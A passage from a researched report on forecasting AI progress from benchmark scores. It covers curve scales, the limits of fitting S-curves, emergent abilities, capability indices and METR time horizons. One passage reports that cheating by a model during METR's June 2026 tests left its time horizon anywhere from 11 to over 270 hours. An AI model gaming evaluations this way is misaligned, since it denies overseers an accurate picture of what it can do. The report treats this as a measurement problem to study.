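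Charts draw on the small share of tests that become popular. Ott and colleagues found that, among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular fifth or so were used as much as all the others combined. As in the ImageNet contest, more entries should raise the record faster. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) fits this expectation. Among the tests with public rankings that it compared, the few with very many submissions were those on which machines had outperformed people, while the less used tests showed no pattern.

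Rising scores could also attract more entrants, rather than result from them. In either case, popular tests would make progress look faster than it was on a typical test. The size of this bias is uncertain, since Akhtar and colleagues found no clear link between citations and saturation. Tests also become popular for reasons that have little to do with how fast scores rise. Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most used datasets with 20 of the least used, and found that 35% of the popular ones had their own public ranking, while none of the unpopular ones did.

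The choice of tasks can change which system holds the record. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the average SuperGLUE scores of about 55 models for every possible set of four of the benchmark's eight tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. If SuperGLUE's makers had kept other tasks, a curve of the best average score would have passed through different systems, but there is no general reason to expect that it would have risen faster or slower.

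## The mathematics of extending a curve

A forecast from benchmark scores depends on the scale used to plot them and the shape of the curve drawn through them, and there is rarely enough data to determine either. When there are only a handful of scores, changing the scale or the curve can alter the forecast more than adding another year of results would.

### Four kinds of straight line

The simplest forecast extends a straight line, but a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Let $e$ be the error rate and $t$ the year.

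| Scale | Straight line | What stays the same each year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error (or accuracy) | $e = a - bt$ | percentage points removed |
| Log error | $\ln e = a - bt$ | share of the remaining errors removed |
| Inverse error | $1/e = a + bt$ | extra items per mistake |
| Logit | $\ln\frac{1-e}{e} = a + bt$ | factor by which the odds of a right answer grow |

The inverse of the error rate is the average number of items per mistake. A 10% error rate means one mistake in every ten items, and a 5% rate means one in every twenty. A straight line on the logit scale is a logistic curve when plotted as accuracy, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at 100%.

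A forecaster in 2014 could have drawn each kind of line through two winning ImageNet error rates, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014.

| Scale | Forecast for 2015 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 1.9% | below zero |
| Log error | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Inverse error | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Logit | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Actual winner | 3.6% | 2.3% |

The raw-error line reaches an impossible value within two years. The other three give possible values, but the inverse-error forecast for 2017 is twice the log-error forecast. The actual result fell between those two forecasts.

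Log error and logit nearly agree here because accuracy is high. They differ greatly on hard tests, where accuracy is low. A rise from 1% to 2% accuracy doubles the odds of a right answer but removes only about 1% of the errors, so the same gain looks like rapid progress on the logit scale and almost none on the log error scale.

### How many years ahead was AlexNet?

The scale also changes how surprising a past result looks. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* asks how far AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, jumped ahead of the earlier trend. The winning errors were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The method, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, converts the jump into years:

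$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{progress since the last point}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last point}$$

On the raw scale, the error fell by 2.4 points in the first year and 9.4 in the second. At the first year's pace, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the earlier trend.

| Scale | Gain, 2010–11 | Gain, 2011–12 | Ratio | Jump |
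|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| Log error (halvings) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| Inverse error (images per mistake) | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 years |
| Logit | 0.12 | 0.57 | 4.7 | 3.7 years |

AI Impacts rounds the first three results to 3, 4 and 6 years. The logit row applies the same method to a scale the group did not use.

AI Impacts considers log and inverse error more plausible than raw error. Going from 50% error to 49% and going from 2% to 1% both remove one percentage point, but the second halves the number of mistakes and is presumably much harder. This argument counts against the raw scale, but it doesn't show whether log or inverse error is better.

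AlexNet falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump on all of these scales. That result could easily change, though, because the earlier trend consists of a single year's change. If the 2011 winner had scored 26.8% instead of 25.8%, the jump would have been 6 years by raw error, 9 by log error and 12 by inverse error. The group calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". It also distinguishes large jumps from clear departures from an established trend.

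### Slowing on one scale, steady on another

In January 2017, Sarah Constantin's blog post *performance trends in ai* (srconstantin, 2017) reviewed progress in games, vision, speech and language. Constantin wrote that gains in image recognition seemed to be "flattening out" as machines reached human accuracy, and suggested that deep learning might be close to its limits on ImageNet and MNIST.

Accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%, so Constantin soon published a correction in a second post, plotting the negative logarithm of the error rate for six image recognition tests. All except possibly MNIST showed a positive trend. Some of the trends were clearly straight, and the ImageNet results looked straight too. After changing the scale, Constantin revised the forecast and now expected more computing power and data to bring steady improvement, at least for a while.

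Progress on ImageNet looks even faster when measured in images per mistake than on a log error scale. The table compares each year's gain in images per mistake with its gain in percentage points.

| Year | Points removed | Extra images per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 2017 | 0.7 | 10.1 |

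By points, the last two years were the slowest of all. By images per mistake, 2017 was the second fastest.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the general point that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. The report found "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" in various forms of machine learning, but warned that percentages may not track what people care about. In machine translation, for example, a one-point gain arguably adds much more to the software's usefulness at 90% accuracy than at 30%.

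The right scale depends partly on the purpose. If a person corrects every mistake, the amount of work grows with the raw error rate. If a system runs unattended until its first mistake, the inverse of the error rate matters more.

Some slowdowns appear on every reasonable scale. For parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of sentences, Grace lists accuracies of 60–77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. Even from the best 1989 figure, error more than halved in three years, then fell by only about a third in the next sixteen. The number of items per mistake rose from about 4 to 10 in the first period and only from 10 to 15 in the much longer second period. The tests differed slightly, but a slowdown this large probably does not come from the choice of scale.

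Grace's finding described the past accurately but would have made a poor forecast. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a summary of her report, adds that there had generally been more progress in machine learning since.

A raw scale can also make a forecast too optimistic. Grace reproduces a 2003 extrapolation by the speech researcher Roger Moore. In the results he used, word error fell by a constant number of points each time the training data grew by a constant factor. Those lines, when extended, reach zero errors at between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. A straight line on a log-error scale would never reach zero, however much data was added.

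### Why early scores cannot fix the ceiling

An S-shaped curve seems to avoid these problems, since it can rise quickly at first and slow down later. The logistic curve has three unknowns: the ceiling $L$, the growth rate $k$ and the midpoint $t_0$, the date when the score reaches half the ceiling.

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Suppose scores on two tests grow at the same rate, 0.8 a year. The first test has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at 6 years. The second has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint at 5.13 years.

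| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 31% | 24% |
| 7 | 69% | 41% |
| 10 | 96% | 49% |

The curves stay within 0.7 points of each other through year three but are 47 points apart by year ten. On a test of 1,000 items, chance alone typically moves a score near 8% by about 0.9 points, so a forecaster with only the first three years of scores could not tell which curve they were following.

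The algebra shows why. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is close to

$$y(t) \approx L e^{-kt_0} \times e^{kt}$$

Early scores are enough to estimate the growth rate $k$ and the product $Le^{-kt_0}$, but not the ceiling $L$ and the midpoint $t_0$ separately. Halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint earlier by $\ln 2 / k$, here 0.87 years, leaves the product unchanged.

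Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe the same problem through the equation that generates the curve:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

The ceiling affects growth only through the braking term in brackets, which is close to 1 while scores are low. In year three of the example, it is 0.92 for the higher ceiling and 0.85 for the lower one. A forecaster would have to detect that difference in the growth rate from a few noisy scores. After the midpoint, a forecaster can learn a lot about the ceiling from new scores, but little about the original growth rate.

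All this assumes that the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give an example of an S-shaped curve that is purely exponential until the score reaches half the ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited, perfect data could not reveal the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to such data would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, along with what they call "spurious certainty".

Fitted logistic curves also tend to predict a slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the real midpoint arrived, the estimated midpoint moved with the date of the forecast, so the slowdown always seemed about to begin. They see a similar pattern in decades of failed predictions that world oil production was about to peak. One paper of July 2020 forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021,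 when Sandberg and colleagues were writing, the count had already passed ten times that number.

*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It also reports that some forecasters do not trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve reaches its midpoint. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an "extremely wide confidence region" for the ceiling when the data cover only the early and middle parts of the curve.

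Benchmark scores are easier to extrapolate than oil production or epidemics in one respect, because they cannot exceed 100%. Fixing the curve's ceiling at 100% removes one unknown, but wrong reference answers often make the true ceiling lower, and a small difference in the ceiling matters when scores are close to it. Suppose a score rises from 85% to 90%. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of points gained to points remaining grows from 5.7 to 9, a factor of 1.6. With a ceiling of 94%, it grows from 9.4 to 22.5, a factor of 2.4. On a logit scale, which uses the logarithm of this ratio, the same five-point rise is almost twice as large with the lower ceiling.

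### Growth curves fitted to five language-model tests

Krakauer fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the record scores on each of five tests. The Gompertz curve is an S-shape that slows down more gradually than the logistic. The logistic curve for MMLU levels off at 94%. The table gives each fit's AIC, a measure that is lower, and therefore better, when a curve is closer to the data and has fewer parameters. A difference of one or two is very weak evidence that one fit is better than another.

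| Test | Scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Ceiling of best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH (competition maths) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |

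The best-fitting curve for HumanEval scores levels off at 104%, which no system can score. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that the test has not saturated, but it is also a sign that ten record scores were too few to locate the ceiling.

The choice of shape is just as uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the straight line fits clearly worse than the two S-curves, which are practically tied. On HumanEval and GSM8K, as on MMLU, all three shapes fit about equally well. Each S-curve has four parameters, so with seven scores the usual small-sample correction to AIC would clearly favor the straight line on MMLU, even though a rising line must be wrong in the long run because it eventually passes 100%.

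Choosing a curve by how well it fits the data can be unreliable. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 warning from Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known curves and found that measures of fit were inadequate for identifying which curve had produced the data.

### Scoring rules that create jumps

Some tests give credit only if every step of a long answer is right. If a task has ten steps and mistakes are independent, a system that gets each step right with probability $p$ solves the task with probability $p^{10}$. The table shows results for a system whose error rate on each step halves every year.

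| Year | Accuracy per step | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 4 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 78% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 88% |

Progress on the steps is constant on the log-error scale, but the test score stays near zero, then rises by about 25 points a year, then slows. A forecaster who saw only the test scores would probably look for causes of a breakthrough and a plateau.

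A scoring rule with a cutoff produces an even more abrupt change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a test that records only whether a hidden score exceeds a threshold. The hidden score rises smoothly with the model's size, but the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes the threshold, even if nothing unusual happens to the model at that size.

Extrapolation is at issue in a debate about "emergent abilities". The usual definition, from Jason Wei and colleagues, is abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

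Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps mostly come from the scoring. They start from the well-supported finding that a model's average prediction error on text falls smoothly as the model grows. The chance of getting one token (a word fragment or, here, a digit) right therefore also rises smoothly. If an answer has $L$ tokens and all must be right, then

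$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

For the addition example with three-digit answers, this implies per-digit accuracies of roughly 22%, 43% and 93%. The rise from 43% to 93% is still large, but the last model is also 13 times the size of the second, and the sudden leap has mostly disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. By adding more test questions, they also found that even the small models did better than chance. Such low success rates can go undetected on a short test. A system that gets each step right half the time solves about one ten-step task in a thousand, so it would score zero on a 100-item test about nine times out of ten.

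"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives all-or-nothing credit for a multiple-choice answer. For LaMDA, a Google model, the jumps the paper checked disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how much probability a model gives to the right answer.

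Berti and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000, so counting tokens may measure something other than arithmetic ability. One of the smooth-looking charts also has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Wei and colleagues had already found a few tasks, including one on the periodic table, where scores jumped even with partial credit.

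Changing the scoring rule does not always remove jumps in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked three models during training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, performance began to improve once prediction error fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when they used the Brier score or the probability the model gave to the correct choice.

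Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that fits some of the evidence on both sides. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), they trained many copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting points. Near the size at which the ability appeared, some copies had learned the task and others had not, and the two groups remained distinct when measured with a continuous score. According to Berti and colleagues, the share of successful copies rose smoothly with size. Because developers usually train each large model only once, a jump in a single series of models can be both real and partly due to luck.

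Sun and Wang examined two collections of published models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Their finding does not contradict Zhao's result, because pooling thousands of differently trained models would smooth out many individual jumps.

The scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but it doesn't explain every jump. For a forecaster, Schaeffer and colleagues' most useful advice is to record partial credit, which can show progress while the official score is still zero. The official score still matters, because if a ten-step task is worthless unless every step is right, the usefulness of attempts at it rises as abruptly as the figures in the last column of the table.

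### Error bars for an extrapolation

The textbook 95% interval for a forecast from a straight line is

$$\hat{y} \pm t^{*} s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the forecast for year $x$, $s$ is the typical scatter of the $n$ points around the line, and $\bar{x}$ is their average year. The multiplier $t^{*}$ is about 2 when there are many points, 2.8 when there are six and 12.7 when there are three. For next year's score, the interval extends about 4 times the scatter in each direction with six yearly points and 23 times with three. With only two points, as there were before AlexNet, the line passes through both and the formula gives no interval.

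Even with six good points, the formula leaves out a larger source of uncertainty, the choice of curve. For the six ImageNet winners from 2012 to 2017, a straight line fitted to the log errors accounts for 97% of the variation in log error, and a straight line fitted to the inverse errors accounts for 97% of the variation in inverse error. Extended to 2020, the two lines give very different forecasts.

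| Scale | Forecast error for 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log error | 0.57% | 0.28% to 1.2% |
| Inverse error | 1.5% | 1.3% to 1.9% |

The intervals do not overlap. Each describes the uncertainty only if its scale is right, and the fit does not show which scale is right. A realistic range would cover at least both intervals and allow for the possibility that wrong labels keep the official error from falling that far.

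Record scores need wider intervals than this formula gives, partly because they depend on how many teams enter. If attempts vary at random around an average, the best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above it and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A forecast of record scores therefore assumes that the number of attempts will keep growing in the same way. A lucky record also stands until someone beats it, so neighbouring points on a record curve share the same luck, but the formula treats their errors as independent. Average scores are steadier, but they measure typical rather than best performance and can fall simply because weaker teams join.

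A current dispute shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. METR, an AI evaluation group, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR fitted an exponential curve to this measure, which has no upper limit, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models from the same data and estimated that growth began to slow on 6 June 2025.

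Ge and colleagues' curve has a much smaller average squared error than METR's, 27 against 340. But they chose it to minimise that error, which gives most weight to the few largest horizons, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every doubling equal weight. The estimated turning point is only five months before the newest model in the data. Sandberg and colleagues would expect a fitted S-curve to put it there whether or not growth was slowing. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either curve, and say their aim was to show that the exponential forecast is fragile. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's plot still showed exponential growth when its updates ended in May 2026.

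The points on that plot are uncertain too. METR estimates each horizon by fitting a logistic curve to one model's successes and failures, then fits the trend as if those estimates were exact. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* applies new statistical models to the same results and gets different horizons. An interval based only on the scatter around the trend omits the uncertainty in the horizons themselves.

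## Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Many language tests stop separating the best models within a couple of years, which leaves a curve too short to extend with much confidence. The main response has been to join many tests, easy and hard, into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, ranging from WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Google DeepMind funded the work, and three of the five authors are at Epoch AI, which applies the same method to new results in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

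### Linking tests that share no models

The method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small gain in capability lets a model answer most of them. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The program doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

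The team had 1,324 scores, which is only a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. The rest of the comparisons run through chains of overlapping results, as in this made-up example:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 92% | 8% | |
| Newer model | | 92% | 8% |

Suppose every slope is 5 and test A has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 92% on a test is then 0.5 units above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 8% is 0.5 units below. The older model is therefore at 0.5, test B at 1.0, the newer model at 1.5 and test C at 2.0. Tests A and C have no model in common, but their links through test B show that C is two units harder than A.

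An error in one link shifts every estimate that depends on it. If 6% of test A's official answers are wrong, its ceiling is 94%, and the older model's 92% is close to the highest possible score. The model's estimated capability would then rise by 0.3, to about 0.8, and the estimates for test B, the newer model and test C would rise by the same amount. The basic formula assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that wrong official answers and lucky guesses can narrow that range.

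Real data contain many chains, so errors partly cancel, and the team left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When few scores link two sets of data, their scales can differ. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, describes a version that Anthropic runs on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Its numbers are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because so few scores connect it to the public data.

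The scores also don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. So does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The estimates barely changed when they used other benchmarks as the reference.

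### Steady growth, sudden scores

On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The table shows how scores on two tests of equal difficulty but different slopes would change if models improved at exactly that pace.

| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score with slope 5 | Score with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 2 | −0.55 | 6% | 37% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
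| 4 | +0.55 | 94% | 63% |
| 5 | +1.10 | 99.6% | 75% |

On the steep test, scores barely rise at first, then jump from 6% to 94% in two years, then stop rising. The same models improve slowly and steadily on the other test. The jump occurs even with ordinary scoring because the steep test's questions are so similar in difficulty. All-or-nothing scoring can also produce a jump like this.

New tests are the hardest to place on the scale. Suppose the best model has scored 2% on one, and weaker models have scored about zero. If the slope is 5, the test is 0.8 units above the best model, and steady growth would bring the score to 50% in 1.4 years. If the slope is 2, the test is 1.9 units above it, and reaching 50% would take 3.5 years. We can hardly tell the two slopes apart from scores near zero, for much the same reason that we cannot determine a logistic curve's ceiling from early scores.

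Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests in this way. If so, using those difficulty estimates to predict when models will master a test will tend to give too late a date.

### The projection to 2028 and the models of 2026

The 95% interval for the growth rate is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. One year's growth is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting (2.65). Extending the line gives about 4.4 units by October 2028, or roughly three more steps of that size.

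The main analysis starts in 2023 because earlier data are sparse. Including the earlier models lowers growth to 0.42 units a year and the projection to about 3.8. The starting date therefore affects estimated growth on this scale, just as it affects the apparent speed on the combined chart. Leaving out benchmarks at random had much less effect, with a median growth rate of 0.54.

Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale from the paper's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 points on Epoch AI's scale. On that scale, the paper's trend is about 13 points a year, and its projection for October 2028 is about 192. The last column of the table extends that trend from GPT-5.

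| Date | Best model | Index score | Paper's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 150 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 155 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 | 159 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 161 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| November 2026 | highest score listed | 173 | 167 |

The first four scores are from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The fifth is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the last is from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares that model with the records.

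The 2026 models scored higher than projected. The November score is above the top of the paper's interval, which would be about 171 at that date. The record score had risen by 23 of the 42 points projected by October 2028, in a little over a third of the time.

Some of the lead may come from Epoch AI recalculating every score when new results arrive. GPT-5.2's score rose from 153 in the September data to 155 in the November data, though the model had not changed. Single scores are also uncertain by several points. For example, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

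A newer trend line from Epoch AI uses only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models, and projects a score between 165 and 175 in late November, so a score of 173 is within the expected range. But from June to mid-August, no release in the data beat Claude Fable 5. A forecaster would probably have concluded in August that progress was slowing, and in November that it was speeding up.

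The evidence that growth sped up in 2024 is fairly good, but narrower than the index's name suggests. Ho and colleagues found growth of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. When they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a stronger check by comparing how well eight curve shapes predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Those three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a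 year of results from before reasoning models.

### Measuring tasks by human working time

An index score of 166 means nothing by itself. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has a unit that anyone can understand. METR obtains it in three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
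2. The model attempts the same tasks with no time limit.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For a model with horizon $h$ and a task of length $t$, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

This is almost the same formula as Ho and colleagues', with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of the task's length as difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, whereas Ho and colleagues infer it from the models' scores.

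A model with a two-hour horizon still fails some tasks that take a person less than two hours. If $\beta$ is 0.6, it completes 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80% reliability could count on it only for tasks of up to about 24 minutes.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
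| o3 | April 2025 | almost 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR's time horizon doubled about every three months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, compared with every seven months over the longer record. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and METR changed its tasks in between. But Epoch AI also finds that progress on METR's measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

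The scale was meant to outlast ordinary benchmarks, but it is also close to saturation because it is running out of long tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. A January update (METR, 2026) had already enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five take 16 hours or more, so one more success changes a model's success rate on these by 20 percentage points.

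Cheating by the models caused more trouble in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert reports three possible horizons:

- about 11 hours if a run with cheating counts as a failure;
- about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out;
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

The first and last figures are more than four doublings apart, or over two and a half years of progress at the seven-month pace. METR considered none of them robust. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts a results file that has no record-setting model later than April 2026. The time horizon therefore provides little information about the models that raised the index that autumn.

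Critics also question what the hours mean. METR counts only the times of people who complete a task, so a task that most experts fail but two finish quickly counts as short. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and Poleg cautions that they do not represent every job an AI system could do. The statistical dispute over METR's fitted curves makes the horizons more uncertain.

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's. Their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, while scores on GPQA Diamond alone, the graduate-level science test, explained 75%. This is only some reassurance that the two scales track the same thing, because capability scores and time horizons both rise with almost every new generation of models.

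The team also used the relationship to convert its 2028 projection into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Its formula gives that result only if a week has 168 hours. The projection equals about 70 working weeks of 40 hours, far longer than any task on which METR has tested the relationship.

### Is ability one number?

Both scales rank models in a single order. If one model is better at programming and another at reading images, no single order can be right for both skills.

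In Ho and colleagues' data, the clearest exceptions to a single scale are on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

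A different mix of tests could also have reversed the order at the top of the index. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Lee reports that it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The two models tied on another combined index, from Artificial Analysis (2026). Ho and colleagues point out that even splitting a benchmark into two halves would change the result, because its questions would then count double.

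These differences are small compared with the gap between an old model and a new one. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single capability number accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Krakauer's factor analysis also supports using one number as a reasonable approximation. Across 19 models and five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, one factor explained 90% of the variation. In people, the corresponding factor typically explains 40% to 60%.

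To remove the effect of general improvement over time, Krakauer also fitted a line through each test's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. One factor still explained 77% of the variation, and a comparison with randomly shuffled data showed no reliable second factor.

Krakauer nonetheless argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After it was removed, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. That average is weak evidence, because with five tests the calculation gives about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The tests have nearly equal weight in the factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and an above-average result on one test must be offset by below-average results on others.

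Among the pairs that stayed positive, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (+0.59), and school mathematics with short programming tasks (+0.53). Hard reasoning and routine execution may therefore be partly separate skills, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 19 models.

A forecaster can probably treat ability as one number when comparing models released a year or two apart, but not when comparing rivals from the same month. A record index score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

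### Speech and image records

Neither scale covers the older records. Almost all the data behind the index are from 2023 or later, and the earliest model METR tested is from 2019. The 38 benchmarks do not include MNIST, Switchboard or ImageNet, so no chain of shared results connects GPT-5 to AlexNet or to the speech recognisers of the 1990s.

Someone could build such a chain, since general models can now take the old tests. But GPT-5.4 scores lower on ImageNet's official labels than ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015. If ImageNet linked the two eras, the formula would rank ResNet-152, which can only sort photographs into 1,000 categories, above a model that can also write software and answer graduate-level science questions.

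## How past predictions of test scores turned out

Ho and colleagues' projection runs to October 2028, so nobody can fully score it yet, but the target dates of many older forecasts have passed. Some of those forecasts came from curves that researchers fitted to earlier models' results, and others were people's written predictions, sometimes with prize money at stake. Researchers can also score a curve without waiting by running a backtest, in which they hide the strongest models' results, fit the curve to the rest, and check how far its predictions are from the hidden results.

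### Extending GPT-3's scores to PaLM

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave test scores for eight models of the same design but different sizes. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used them to estimate how well still larger models would do on 11 categories of test, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension. The method had three steps:

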